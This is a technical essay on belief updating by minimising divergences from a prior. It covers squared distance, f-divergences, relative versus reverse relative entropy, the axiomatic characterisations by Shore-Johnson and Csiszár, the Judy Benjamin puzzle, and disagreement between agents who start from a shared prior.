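Under squared distance, the marginal cost of raising a state's probability is 2·(p − q), which depends on the difference between p and q, not their ratio. The agent therefore minimizes the cost of making E more probable by adding the same amount to every state in E. When it learns that the first state is false, it redistributes that state's probability of 0.5, and each of the other two states gains 0.25.

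This can be a large change for a rare state. From q = (0.5, 0.499, 0.001), the agent would move to (0, 0.749, 0.251), which raises the third state's probability from one in a thousand to about one in four. When probabilities have to fall, squared distance can rule out a state that the agent learned nothing about in particular. If q is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the agent learns that the first state has probability 0.9, squared distance takes 0.2 from each of the others, so the new belief is (0.9, 0.1, 0). Jeffrey's rule gives (0.9, 0.06, 0.04).

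Dominiak and colleagues (2023) think the equal split has some descriptive merit, since experiments find that people neglect prior odds and lean towards uniform distributions. The philosophical argument for squared distance is based on accuracy, not on how it treats learned events.

Changing the odds between the remaining states can also reverse an agent's preference between bets. With q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a bet that pays 7 units of utility in the second state has an expected utility of 2.1, and one that pays 10 in the third has an expected utility of 2.0, so the agent prefers the first bet. After learning that the first state is false, a Bayesian values the bets at 4.2 and 4.0 and still prefers the first. The squared-distance agent values them at 3.85 and 4.5 and now prefers the second.

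Suppose this agent starts with the second bet. It would pay 0.05 units to swap it for the first. If it then learned that the first state is false, it would pay again to swap back, and would have paid twice to own the bet it started with. If the first state is true, both bets pay nothing and the agent has paid once. Either way, it would have done better by never trading.

### From the rule back to the cost

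Dynamic consistency requires that learning about E not cause such reversals. In their paper on general information, Dominiak and colleagues extend this requirement from events to reports of the form "E has probability α", for any α above zero, and call the extended axiom informational dynamic consistency. It requires that if two plans have the same outcomes outside E, the agent prefers the same one before and after the report. Dominiak and colleagues prove that, for agents who follow the nearest-belief rule, the axiom holds exactly when the agent keeps the prior odds between the states inside E.

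They then show that informational dynamic consistency nearly determines the form of the cost. Their theorem covers costs that are a sum over states, Σ dᵢ(pᵢ, qᵢ), where each term has a positive second derivative in pᵢ. If an agent with such a cost satisfies the axiom, the cost is an f-divergence with a strictly convex f, apart from constants and subject to a limit on how large the probabilities in p can be.

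The proof compares marginal costs. Let state 1 be the least probable under q, and suppose the agent learns that states 1 and i together have probability α. At the cheapest split of α, the marginal costs of the two states are equal, since otherwise shifting some probability from one to the other would save something. By the axiom, that split keeps the odds at q₁ to qᵢ, so the ratio p/q is the same in both states. Varying α then shows that the two marginal costs agree whenever the two ratios agree:

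dᵢ′(p) = d₁′(q₁·p/qᵢ)

Each state's marginal cost is therefore the same function of p/q. Integrating it gives terms of the form q·f(p/q), plus constants that don't affect any choice.

The theorem limits p because α cannot exceed 1. The comparison covers probabilities of state i only up to qᵢ/(qᵢ + q₁), the probability state i would have if the agent knew that state 1 or state i was true. With q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the theorem covers beliefs that give the three states at most 0.714, 0.6 and 0.5, so it doesn't determine, for example, the cost of becoming 90% sure of the first state. The limit disappears if the agent keeps the odds from every possible reference belief. The theorem also requires at least three states, because with two the report fixes the whole belief and any cost satisfies the axiom.

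The assumptions on the cost are described as minor and technical, but one of them, additivity, excludes many costs. One example is relative entropy plus the square of the chi-squared divergence. After any report that E has probability α, the belief given by Jeffrey's rule minimises both parts, and therefore their sum. The sum is strictly convex and zero only at q, but in general it isn't an f-divergence. Requiring an update to keep the odds rules out squared distance, but it singles out the f-divergences only among costs that add up over states, and it doesn't favour one f-divergence over another.

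### Measuring from a distorted reference belief

The underreacting agent described earlier departs from Bayes' rule even though its cost is an ordinary f-divergence, because it measures that cost from a distorted version of q. The formula uses δ(q) in place of q, where δ is a function that turns each prior probability into a positive weight. The proof above still works because it doesn't require q to add up to one over all states. On learning E, the agent divides the weight δ(q) of each state in E by the total weight of E, as a Bayesian with a different prior would.

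If δ raises each probability to a power, this is a special case of a rule that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980. Under Grether's rule, the probability of a state after a signal is proportional to

(probability of the signal in that state)^b × (prior probability of the state)^a

Bayes' rule is the case a = b = 1. We can treat each pair of a state and a signal as a single larger state, so that receiving a signal means learning an event. The prior probability of a pair is the product of the state's probability and the signal's probability in that state. Raising this product to a power raises both factors to the same power, so the distorted cost covers only the case a = b.

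In an example from Dominiak and colleagues (2023), the high state has prior probability 0.625 and the signal is correct 60% of the time. The table gives the probability of the high state after each signal.

| Exponents | After a high signal | After a low signal |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 (Bayes) | 0.714 | 0.526 |
| a = 0.8, b = 0.8 | 0.676 | 0.521 |
| a = 0.8, b = 1.4 | 0.726 | 0.460 |

The last agent gives the prior too little weight and the signal too much, so a single low signal moves its belief below even odds. No single power applied to q can produce this pattern, but distorting the prior and the signal's reliability separately inside the cost can.

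Other choices of δ give other biases. One models confirmation bias by adding a bonus to any state with probability above 1/2 under q. With q = (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) and a bonus of 0.2, an agent who learns that the third state is false gives the first a probability of 0.696, compared with 0.632 under Bayes' rule. If the agent instead learns that the first state is false, the agent's beliefs match Bayes' rule, because neither remaining state gets the bonus. An S-shaped δ can make the agent overreact to some events and underreact to others.

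A distortion of this kind also makes the result depend on whether the agent learns events together or one after the other. Suppose two states have prior odds of 7 to 1, and δ raises probabilities to the power 0.8. After learning an event that contains both states, the agent has odds of about 4.7 to 1. If the agent takes this belief as its new q and then learns a second event that contains both, the odds fall to about 3.5 to 1. Learning both events at once would leave them at 4.7 to 1. Under Bayes' rule the odds would stay at 7 to 1 in either case, because neither event distinguishes between the two states.

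### Events with prior probability zero

If q gives E probability zero, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. This can happen in game theory when a player makes a move that the others were certain would not occur. The usual f-divergences don't determine a new belief either, because they assign the same cost to every belief that gives E probability one. That cost is infinite for relative entropy and chi-squared, and 2 for squared Hellinger.

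Squared distance gives an answer even when the agent learns an event to which q assigned probability zero. Dominiak and colleagues describe a coin that can land on heads, on tails, on either of two edges or at either of two marked spots, where q assigns a half each to heads and tails. If the agent learns that neither face came up, squared distance assigns 0.25 to each of the other four states. But an agent might reasonably find landing on an edge far less surprising than landing exactly on a mark, and squared distance cannot represent that difference.

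The game theorist Roger Myerson introduced conditional probability systems in 1986. Such a system specifies a belief p_E for every event E, and requires that p_E(s) = p_F(s)·p_E(F) for every event F contained in E and every state s in F. If p_E(F) is positive, this is Bayes' rule. If p_E(F) is zero, both sides are zero and the equation doesn't restrict p_F. Dominiak and colleagues show that every such system is equivalent to an ordered list of beliefs, no two of which give positive probability to the same state. After learning E, the agent takes the first belief on the list that gives E positive probability and conditionalises it on E.

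In the coin example, the second belief on the list gives one edge a probability of 7/8 and the other, worn edge 1/8. An agent who learns that neither face came up adopts this belief. If it then learns that the coin isn't on the first edge either, it becomes certain of the worn edge, even though the marked spots are still possible. It turns to the third belief, which splits the probability between the marks, only after ruling out both edges. A single cost can produce all of these changes if it measures each new belief from the first belief on the list that overlaps with it, and adds a penalty for each place further down the list that this first overlapping belief sits. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021) describe such a cost in *Minimum Distance Belief Updating with General Information*, an early draft of *Inertial Updating with General Information*, as an extension that depends on which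 states a belief gives positive probability.

In Pietro Ortoleva's 2012 hypothesis-testing model, the agent can abandon q even after events that were merely improbable. The agent has a prior over beliefs as well as over states, and a threshold ε. If q(E) is above ε, it conditionalises q on E. Otherwise, it picks the belief with the highest product of its weight in the prior over beliefs and the probability it gives to E, and conditionalises that belief on E.

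Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.9 to the hypothesis that a coin is fair and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it lands heads 95% of the time. Its initial belief q follows the first hypothesis. Ten heads in a row have a probability of about 0.001 if the coin is fair and 0.599 if it is biased. Since 0.001 is below the threshold ε = 0.01, the agent rejects q. Multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gives to the ten heads yields 0.0009 for the first and 0.0599 for the second. The agent therefore adopts the second hypothesis outright and puts the chance of another head at 0.95, whereas conditionalising q would have left it at 0.5.

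Dominiak and colleagues prove that the hypothesis-testing model and the nearest-belief rule allow the same behaviour after events. Every conditional probability system therefore fits the hypothesis-testing model with ε = 0, but the converse is false. The equivalence makes the nearest-belief rule more plausible as a description of people who change their minds abruptly. It also shows that the rule excludes little when the cost can be any function with its lowest value at q.

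### Could the agent treat every statement as a signal?

A Bayesian can object that no cost is needed. When a doctor says that 80% of similar patients improved, the event the patient has learned is that the doctor said so. The patient could have a prior over pairs of health outcomes and possible statements, and conditionalise on the statement. The patient would then allow for doctors rounding down out of caution or mentioning only encouraging figures, whereas a patient following the nearest-belief rule takes the 80% at face value.

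Part of the reply is that nobody has such a prior. It would have to cover everything a doctor might say and how likely each statement is in each state. Diaconis and Zabell had similarly called it forced and unrealistic to assign prior probabilities to many kinds of sensory experience. The 2021 draft adds, following an argument by Chen Zhao, that a larger state space would not solve the problem, because someone could tell the patient that one outcome-and-statement pair is more likely than another, and this is again not an event.

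In the paper that grew out of this draft, Dominiak and colleagues also reply formally with what they call an "anything goes" result. They consider a finite collection of statements that includes one for every event. They assume only that when the agent learns an event E, it doesn't lower the probability of any state in E and does lower the probability of every state outside E. Any updating rule that meets this condition is Bayesian under some assumption about how likely each statement is in each state, however the rule responds to the other statements.

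The construction uses the fact that under Bayesian updating, the possible new beliefs must average to q when each is weighted by the probability of the statement that leads to it. Conversely, suppose some positive weights make the new beliefs average to q. Let λ be the weight of a statement and p the belief it leads to. If the statement has probability λ·p(s)/q(s) in each state s, then Bayes' rule gives the belief p. The paper's condition on events guarantees that such weights exist.

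Even the squared-distance agent can act like a Bayesian in this way. Let q be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and suppose a speaker always names one state that is false. The agent moves to (0, 0.55, 0.45), (0.65, 0, 0.35) or (0.6, 0.4, 0) when the speaker names the first, second or third state. With weights of 6/31, 10/31 and 15/31, these beliefs average to q. The agent therefore acts like a Bayesian who thinks the speaker names the first state with probability 11/31 if the second state is true, and 13.5/31 if the third is. Hearing that the first state is false is then mild evidence for the third, and the odds of the second against the third move from 3:2 to 11:9. The Monty Hall puzzle involves the same kind of inference, because which door the host opens depends on where the prize is.

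An observer who doesn't know what an agent assumes about the speaker therefore cannot use these beliefs to show that the agent violates Bayes' rule. This result supports the paper's claim that Bayesian updating on statements predicts almost nothing until a theory restricts how the statements arise. It answers the normative objection less well. A patient who knows that a doctor reports only good news has a reason to discount the report, even though other assumptions would justify other beliefs. When the patient knows how the statements arise, the two approaches need not conflict, because the patient can define q over pairs of states and statements, and minimising an f-divergence then gives the Bayesian answer.

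## What singles out relative entropy among the alternatives?

Minimizing any f-divergence with a strictly convex f leads to both Bayes' rule and Jeffrey's rule, so these rules give no reason to prefer one such divergence to another. The divergences can lead to different updates when an agent learns several things at once, or learns new odds between states.

Suppose two unrelated patients each have an even chance of improving. The reference belief q treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations of outcomes has probability 0.25. The agent then learns that the first patient's chance is 0.8 and the second's is 0.7. Updating on each report separately and multiplying gives a probability of 0.56 that both improve. The table shows the results if the agent instead chooses the belief over the four combinations that is nearest to q among those that fit both reports.

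| Cost | Both improve | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Hellinger (squared) | 0.576 | 0.224 | 0.124 | 0.076 |
| Reverse relative entropy | 0.586 | 0.214 | 0.114 | 0.086 |
| Chi-squared | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Only relative entropy keeps the patients' outcomes independent. Under the next two costs, learning that one patient improved makes the other's improvement more likely. Under chi-squared, the agent becomes certain that at least one patient will improve, although neither report mentioned a connection.

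The reason is an identity. If q is the product of two separate beliefs q₁ and q₂, and p₁ and p₂ are what p implies about each patient taken alone, then

D(p‖q) = D(p₁‖q₁) + D(p₂‖q₂) + D(p‖p₁×p₂)

when D is relative entropy. The two reports fix the first two terms, at 0.193 and 0.082. The third measures how far p is from treating the patients as independent, and it is zero only if p does so. Reverse relative entropy also adds up over independent patients, which would give 0.310 here. But it has no such identity for beliefs that link the patients, and the linked belief in the table costs only 0.289.

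### Shore and Johnson's axioms

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson turned this kind of observation into a derivation of relative entropy. They considered agents who learn the expected values of some quantities, or bounds on them, and who pick the new belief by minimising some function. They asked which functions satisfy four axioms:

- *Uniqueness.* The same q and the same information always lead to a single new belief.
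- *Invariance.* The way the agent describes the states doesn't matter. With finitely many states, this means that renumbering them only renumbers the answer.
- *System independence.* Separate information about independent systems gives the same result whether the agent handles the systems one at a time or together. The two patients are a case of this.
- *Subset independence.* Suppose the states divide into groups, and the agent learns each group's total probability and something about the odds inside each group. The new odds inside one group then depend only on the old odds there and on what the agent learned about that group. If a hospital reports how outcomes split among its surgical patients, the split among its other patients stays as it was.

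They concluded that any function satisfying the axioms leads to the same beliefs as relative entropy with the new belief as its first argument. Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation"*, acknowledged a gap in the proof, because the axioms do not imply the result when there are only finitely many states. They repaired it by adding a fifth axiom, that an agent whose q already fits the information keeps q.

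Finitely many states need an extra condition because the four original axioms also allow an agent to ignore q and always adopt the admissible belief with the highest entropy. This agent's beliefs are unique and don't depend on how it numbers the states, and it treats unrelated patients and separate groups separately. But if q is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the agent hears something it already believed, it may still move towards equal probabilities. With continuous quantities, the invariance axiom excludes this agent, since a belief that is even on one scale is uneven on another.

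System independence is the more contested assumption. Shore and Johnson require the product answer whenever the information doesn't mention a connection between the systems. In 1995 the philosopher Jos Uffink objected that consistency requires it only when the agent knows that the systems are independent. Someone told only two separate percentages might suspect that both patients responded to the same new drug. Jizba and Korbel (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, likewise find that the axioms admit a much wider class of entropies than people had thought, including a one-parameter family that they identify. The defence of relative entropy is that q already expresses independence, and the agent has learned nothing against it. This defence is reasonable if q is a considered belief about how the patients are related, but weaker if the agent used a uniform q only for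 lack of a better one.

### Csiszár's route

Shore and Johnson assume that the agent minimises some quantity. Csiszár (1991), in *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?*, derives this assumption, starting from a rule that takes a reference belief and a set of linear constraints and returns one belief that satisfies them. Csiszár (2008), in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures*, restates the results for beliefs over at least five states, all with positive probability.

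The first axiom, regularity, has four parts. The agent keeps q if q fits the constraints. If the belief it chooses also satisfies stricter constraints, it would choose the same belief under those. Its choice changes continuously with the constraints. The fourth part can be pictured with three states, where a single constraint is a line across the triangle of beliefs. Every belief other than q must be the agent's choice on exactly one such line. For a smooth cost, this line is tangent at that belief to the curve of equally costly beliefs.

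The second axiom, locality, resembles subset independence. Suppose some constraints concern only the first three of six states and fix their total probability, while the others concern only the last three. Then the new probabilities of the first three can depend only on the constraints on those states and their probabilities under q.

A rule satisfies both axioms exactly when it minimises a sum over states, Σ dᵢ(pᵢ, qᵢ), where the marginal cost of lowering a probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The sum must also be strictly quasi-convex, so that a mixture of two beliefs costs less than the costlier of them. This result helps with a weakness in Dominiak and colleagues' theorem, which derives f-divergences from dynamic consistency but assumes that the cost adds up over states. Csiszár derives that additivity from locality, a claim about beliefs that someone could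 accept or reject directly.

Two more axioms select the two families of divergences. Weak scaling requires that when the agent learns only the total probability of two states, it keeps their old odds. Given regularity and locality, this holds exactly for f-divergences whose marginal cost is unbounded at zero. This excludes chi-squared because its marginal cost stays finite at zero, which is also why it ruled out the combination in which neither patient improves.

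The other axiom, transitivity, concerns information that arrives in stages. If the agent hears a vague report and then a precise one that includes everything in the first, it must end up with the same belief as if it had heard only the precise one. Reverse relative entropy can violate this, as the example of the two patients shows. Suppose the agent uses it and hears only about the first patient. Its belief becomes (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), in the order of the table. It takes this as its new q and then learns that the chances are 0.8 and 0.7. The nearest belief is now (0.56, 0.24, 0.14, 0.06), which gives joint improvement a probability of 0.56, instead of the 0.586 it would get in one step. Chi-squared also gives 0.56 in two steps, but 0.5 in one.

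Csiszár shows that, given regularity and locality, transitivity holds exactly for Bregman divergences that add up over states. They satisfy an identity that resembles Pythagoras's theorem. If p* is the nearest belief to q under the vague report, then for every p that fits that report,

D(p‖q) = D(p‖p*) + D(p*‖q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so measuring from p* instead of q cannot change which belief is nearest. In the example, the relative entropy is 0.193 for the first step and 0.082 for the second, which add up to the 0.275 for making the move at once.

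How much transitivity should count depends on whether the agent replaces q with its new belief after each update. An agent that keeps a list of everything it has learned and always measures from its original q gets the same answer in one step or two, whichever divergence it uses. Transitivity lets the agent discard the original q after updating and still get that answer.

### The one cost in both families

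Putting the axioms together leaves relative entropy alone. Csiszár's survey calls it "not hard to see" that no other cost is both an f-divergence and a Bregman divergence of the additive kind. The argument compares curvatures. For an f-divergence, the second derivative of a state's term with respect to p is

f″(p/q)/q

The second derivative of a single term with respect to p is f″(p/q)/q for an f-divergence and φ″(p) for an additive Bregman divergence. If a divergence is of both kinds, these are equal for every q, so we can set q = p and obtain φ″(p) = f″(1)/p. Integrating twice gives φ(p) = f″(1)·p·ln p, plus linear terms that cancel in the divergence, so the divergence is relative entropy multiplied by the constant f″(1). Comparing single terms requires a smooth f and at least three states. With two states, p₁ determines p₂, so only the sum of the two second derivatives matters.

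Relative entropy lets an agent keep the old odds when it learns only a total, and learn in stages without remembering where it started. The case for it rests on wanting both properties, since reverse relative entropy has only the first and squared distance has only the second.

### The chain rule

Another way to single out relative entropy starts from how the cost of changing a belief about two variables breaks into parts. Suppose the agent has a joint belief about a patient's diagnosis and the outcome of treatment. It can change the probabilities of the diagnoses, and it can change the probabilities of the outcomes given each diagnosis. More generally, let the states fall into groups, and write P(G) and Q(G) for the new and old probabilities of group G. Then relative entropy satisfies

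D(p‖q) = D(P‖Q) + Σ P(G)·D(p_G‖q_G)

where p_G and q_G are the beliefs conditional on being in G. The total is the cost of changing the group probabilities plus the average cost of changing the beliefs inside the groups, weighted by the new group probabilities.

Csiszár's survey reports a theorem by Kannappan and Ng that this rule nearly determines the cost. The theorem assumes that the rule holds for a single merger of two states, that the order of three states doesn't matter, that keeping an even belief over two states costs nothing, and that the cost meets a mild regularity condition. Only multiples of relative entropy satisfy all four assumptions.

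This result depends heavily on the choice of weights. Chi-squared, Hellinger and both relative entropies belong to a family indexed by a number α, whose members depend on the beliefs through Σ p^α·q^(1−α) or, at α = 0 and α = 1, through the limiting logarithmic forms. Every member obeys the same kind of chain rule, with a weight of P(G)^α·Q(G)^(1−α). This weight is the new probability for relative entropy (α = 1) and the old probability for reverse relative entropy (α = 0). An argument for relative entropy therefore has to justify weighting by the new probabilities, as well as splitting the cost into parts.

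### Judy Benjamin

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen published a puzzle in 1981 whose answer depends on this choice. A soldier called Judy Benjamin is lost during an exercise. She gives probability 1/4 to being in the Red army's headquarters area, 1/4 to being in the area of Red's second company and 1/2 to being in Blue territory. Then an officer tells her by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters area. What probability should she now give to being in Blue territory?

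Many people answer that her probability of being in Red territory should stay at 1/2, because the message was only about what is true if she is there. Her new belief would then be (0.375, 0.125, 0.5). The nearest belief by relative entropy is instead about (0.351, 0.117, 0.533).

The chain rule explains why Blue's probability rises. Moving from even odds to 3 to 1 inside Red territory costs 0.131, and relative entropy multiplies this by the new probability of Red, so Judy can reduce this term by thinking Red less likely. A small enough shift away from 1/2 adds almost no cost of its own, so some shift always lowers the total. At the minimum, the odds of Red against Blue are e^(−0.131), or 0.877 to 1, which puts Blue at 0.533. Under reverse relative entropy, the weight is the old probability of Red, which Judy cannot change, so Blue stays at 1/2.

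| Cost | α | Weight on the change inside a group | Probability of Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 2 | P²/Q | 0.556 |
| Relative entropy | 1 | P | 0.533 |
| Hellinger (squared) | ½ | √(P·Q) | 0.517 |
| Reverse relative entropy | 0 | Q | 0.5 |
| Reverse chi-squared | −1 | Q²/P | 0.464 |

The direction of the shift is odder than its size. If the officer had instead reported odds of 3 to 1 for the second company, relative entropy would also have raised Blue to 0.533. Any odds other than even ones raise it. If Judy knows that the officer is about to report odds between the two companies, she can predict that the report will make Blue more likely, or leave it unchanged if the odds are even. A Bayesian could not predict this, because the beliefs she might hold after a message must average to her belief before it. The relative-entropy agent therefore cannot be a Bayesian under any assumption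 about when the officer sends which odds, unless the officer sometimes sends other kinds of message.

But holding Blue at 1/2 also has an awkward consequence. The table shows the probability of Blue as the reported odds in favour of the headquarters area become more extreme.

| Report | Relative entropy | Reverse relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.5 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.591 | 0.5 |
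| 99 to 1 | 0.654 | 0.5 |
| Second company's area ruled out | 0.667 | 0.667 |

In the last row Judy has learned an event, and Bayes' rule gives Blue a probability of 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. With relative entropy, the probability of Blue approaches 2/3 smoothly. Reverse relative entropy can handle an event only with the repair described earlier, and even then the probability jumps from 1/2 to 2/3 at the end.

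In a 2011 article on the puzzle, Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn defended the answer 1/2 and pointed out that minimising reverse relative entropy yields it. They didn't think one rule would suit every conditional. In an example from this debate, someone sees Sue buying skis and then hears that if Sue passed her exam, her father will take her skiing. That message should make it more likely that she passed. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad resist the conclusion that the right response to a conditional is underdetermined. They separate interpreting evidence from updating on it, and argue that accepted Bayesian norms identify a privileged way to update.

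I think this separation removes part of the puzzle, but not all of it. Judy's officer may know how Red deploys its troops but nothing about where she is. The message is then equally probable whether she is in Red or Blue territory, and conditionalising on it leaves the probability of Blue at 1/2. Or the officer may have a faint signal that counts against the second company's area, and then the probability of Blue should rise. A Bayesian would reach the relative-entropy answer if the message were about 14% more probable in Blue territory than in Red.

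Dominiak and colleagues prove that when an agent knows how probable each message is in each state, every f-divergence can reproduce the Bayesian answer, provided the agent translates the message into the right linear constraint, which depends on f. For relative entropy, the constraint fixes the expected logarithm of the ratio between the message's probability in the true state and its overall probability. If the officer knows only Red's deployments, these ratios are 1.5, 0.5 and 1. Fixing the expected logarithm at 0.065, its value under the Bayesian answer, makes relative entropy give (0.375, 0.125, 0.5). So relative entropy also gives 1/2 if Judy uses this constraint instead of only the 3-to-1 odds. But she needs to know the Bayesian answer, or enough to compute it, before she can write down the constraint.

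### Axioms for the reverse order

Dominiak and colleagues turn the intuition behind the answer 1/2 into an axiom. If an agent learns that an event A is at least as likely as a disjoint event B, *independence of irrelevant events* requires the probabilities of all states outside A and B to stay the same. The strong version extends this to statements of the form "A is at least ρ times as likely as B", for any ρ. With ρ = 3, such a statement amounts to Judy's message, because, of the beliefs that satisfy it, the one closest to her prior has odds of exactly 3 to 1.

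Their other axiom, *scale invariance*, applies to two reports that allow the same odds inside an event E and differ only in E's total probability. Neither report may link the states inside E to those outside. The agent must then end up with the same odds inside E after either report. For example, let q be uniform over four states. One report says that the first three have a total probability of 0.3 and that the first is three times as likely as the second. The other report changes only the total, to 0.9. Under relative entropy, the third state gets 36.3% of the total in both cases. If the cost is relative entropy plus chi-squared, which is also an f-divergence, the third state gets 37.3% of the total when it is 0.3 and 37.9% when it is 0.9.

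With at least four states and a smooth f, an f-divergence satisfies scale invariance for every q exactly when it belongs to the α family. Power functions and the logarithm work because multiplying every probability in E by the same number multiplies all their marginal costs by a common factor in the first case and adds a common constant to them in the second.

Independence of irrelevant events then picks out one member of the family. Suppose A and B start with probabilities a and b, where a is smaller, and the agent learns that A is at least as likely as B. It gives both events the same new probability y. If r is the factor by which all other probabilities change, equating the marginal costs gives

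y/r = ((a^(1−α) + b^(1−α))/2)^(1/(1−α))

The right-hand side is a kind of average of a and b. It is the ordinary average for reverse relative entropy, the geometric mean for relative entropy (the limit as α approaches 1) and the harmonic mean for chi-squared. The other states keep their probabilities only if r = 1, and then y must be (a + b)/2 for the probabilities to sum to 1. When a and b differ, only reverse relative entropy (α = 0) gives this value. In the earlier example, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the three averages are 0.35, 0.316 and 0.286. Chi-squared raises the remaining probability from 0.3 to 0.344, compared with 0.322 under relative entropy.

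The theorem has two versions. With at least four states, reverse relative entropy is the only f-divergence that satisfies both scale invariance and independence of irrelevant events for every q. The strong axiom alone singles it out when there are at least three states. Dominiak and colleagues call reverse relative entropy KL, so their axioms select the opposite argument order to Shore and Johnson's. The two sets of axioms conflict in cases like the two patients, where only relative entropy preserves independence, and cases like Judy's, where only the reverse order leaves the probability of Blue unchanged.

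In an earlier model by Chen Zhao (2022), as Dominiak and colleagues describe it, an agent hears a series of claims that one event is more likely than another and updates by minimising a Kullback-Leibler divergence. Zhao's first axiom requires the agent to keep its belief when a claim agrees with it. The second requires that the order of the claims not matter, so long as they neither reinforce nor contradict each other. Suppose the agent starts with q = (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4) and hears that the first state is at least as likely as the second and that the third is at least as likely as the fourth. Reverse relative entropy gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) and relative entropy gives about (0.19, 0.19, 0.31, 0.31), each regardless of the order of the claims. Order-independence for claims about separate pairs therefore doesn't distinguish the two divergences.

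### Which belief is the sample?

We can use statistics to choose between the two orders without relying on intuitions about Judy. Suppose an army drops 1,000 soldiers at random, with probabilities q = (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) for the two Red areas and Blue territory, and a count then shows that the soldiers in Red territory split 3 to 1. In a large sample of size n, the probability that the observed frequencies are close to p is roughly e^(−n·D(p‖q)), where D is relative entropy. The most probable frequencies that fit the count are therefore those with the smallest D(p‖q), which put about 533 soldiers in Blue territory. This is more than the expected 500 because a lopsided split is less surprising when fewer soldiers are in Red territory.

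Now suppose q records where 1,000 earlier soldiers landed, with 250, 250 and 500 in the three areas. The agent then learns that the true long-run odds inside Red are 3 to 1. Among distributions with those odds, the one that makes the record most likely is the one that minimises reverse relative entropy, (0.375, 0.125, 0.5). The 500 landings in Blue are still the best evidence about Blue, and learning the odds inside Red gives the agent no reason to revise its probability of 0.5.

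So relative entropy suits information about a sample from a known source. When the source is known only from a sample and the information is about the source, relative entropy with its arguments swapped is suitable instead. Judy's case is neither, since her even odds come from having no idea where she is.

Reverse relative entropy can also be interpreted in terms of accuracy. Suppose a belief p incurs a penalty of −ln p(s) when s turns out to be the true state. An agent who minimises reverse relative entropy adopts the admissible belief with the lowest expected penalty under the old belief q. Under Judy's old belief, the expected penalty is 1.112 for the answer that leaves Blue at 1/2 and 1.114 for the relative-entropy answer. Csiszár's survey gives a reason for using the logarithm. With more than two states, it is the only penalty, up to scale and an added constant, that depends solely on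 the probability given to the true state and never gives an agent a reason to misreport its belief. Someone who thinks the penalty should also depend on how the remaining probability is spread has no reason to accept the first of these conditions.

### Disagreement from a shared belief

If no argument forces everyone to use the same cost, two agents can start with the same q, accept the same report and end up with different beliefs. Dominiak and colleagues give a test, applied to pairs of beliefs, for when this can happen among agents who all use f-divergences. The test uses a hypothetical device that reads the true state and outputs a state, sometimes the wrong one. Its outputs follow q whenever the true states do. If such a device turns a belief p′ into a belief p, every f-divergence places p at least as close to q as p′ is, because each ratio p/q is then an average of the ratios p′/q,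 and averaging never raises the expected value of a convex function. When all probabilities are positive, the converse also holds, so if no such device turns either belief into the other, some pair of f-divergences ranks them in opposite ways.

In their example, q is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and the two candidates are (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Their ratios to q are (0.8, 0.8, 1.6) and (1.2, 1.2, 0.4). Neither set of ratios can be produced by averaging the other, because 1.6 is larger than every ratio in the second set and 0.4 is smaller than every ratio in the first, so some costs must rank the two candidates differently. Relative entropy puts the first closer to q, at 0.054 against 0.072. Chi-squared puts them equally close, at 0.12 each. With f(t) = t³ − 1, which penalises large increases more heavily, the second is closer, at 0.312 against 0.408.

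Such disagreement can lead people to bet against each other. Consider again the two agents who start from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and hear from a scientific panel that one of two beliefs is correct. Alice uses reverse relative entropy and adopts (0.335, 0.405, 0.26). Bob uses the Hellinger cost and adopts (0.3, 0.375, 0.325). Someone who used relative entropy would agree with Bob, because his new belief has a relative entropy cost of 0.0234 and Alice's has a cost of 0.0249. Each agent owns 5 units of a good in every state and values x units at √x. Before the report, neither could gain from a trade without hurting the other. Afterwards, Alice gives the second state a probability of 0.405, while Bob gives it 0.375, so both can gain if she gives him 0.19 units in each of the other two states in return for 0.30 units in the second. Keeping 5 units has an expected value of 2.2361 for each of them. Under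 their new beliefs, the trade raises this to 2.2373 for Alice and 2.2368 for Bob.

Dominiak and colleagues conclude that Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, and the theorems that rule out speculative trade between people with a common prior, fail for this kind of information. Those theorems concern people who conditionalise on events in a shared set of possibilities, so the example doesn't contradict them. If Alice and Bob had also shared a belief about what the panel would report in each state, they could have conditionalised on the report and would still agree.

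## What do squared distance and transport distance measure instead?

An f-divergence measures a change of belief by the ratios between new and old probabilities. Squared distance ignores these ratios, but philosophers defend it as the accuracy an agent expects to lose by adopting the new belief. Transport distance depends on how far probability has to move between states, so it accounts for which states are alike.

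### From scoring rules to costs

A scoring rule S(p, s) gives the penalty for holding the belief p when s is the true state. An agent with belief q expects p to incur the penalty Σ q(s)·S(p, s). The rule is strictly proper if this expected penalty is lowest only at p = q, so that every agent expects its own belief to do best. Some natural penalties are not strictly proper. Suppose the penalty is the total absolute difference between p and the truth, where the truth gives the actual state probability 1. An agent with belief (0.6, 0.4) expects a penalty of 0.96 for its own belief but only 0.8 for being certain of the first state.

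In *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, Pettigrew (2022) says that the best existing accuracy arguments for Bayesian norms rest on three conditions: strict propriety, continuity and additivity. Pettigrew sets out to do without additivity.

Every smooth, strictly proper rule generates a Bregman divergence. Let φ(q) be the penalty that q expects for itself, with its sign reversed. For a fixed p, the expected penalty Σ q(s)·S(p, s) is linear in q. With its sign reversed, it touches φ at q = p and lies below φ everywhere else, so it is the tangent to φ at p. The gap between φ and this tangent is the extra penalty that an agent with belief q expects from adopting p:

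Σ q(s)·S(p, s) − Σ q(s)·S(q, s) = φ(q) − φ(p) − ∇φ(p)·(q − p)

This is D(q‖p), with the reference belief first.

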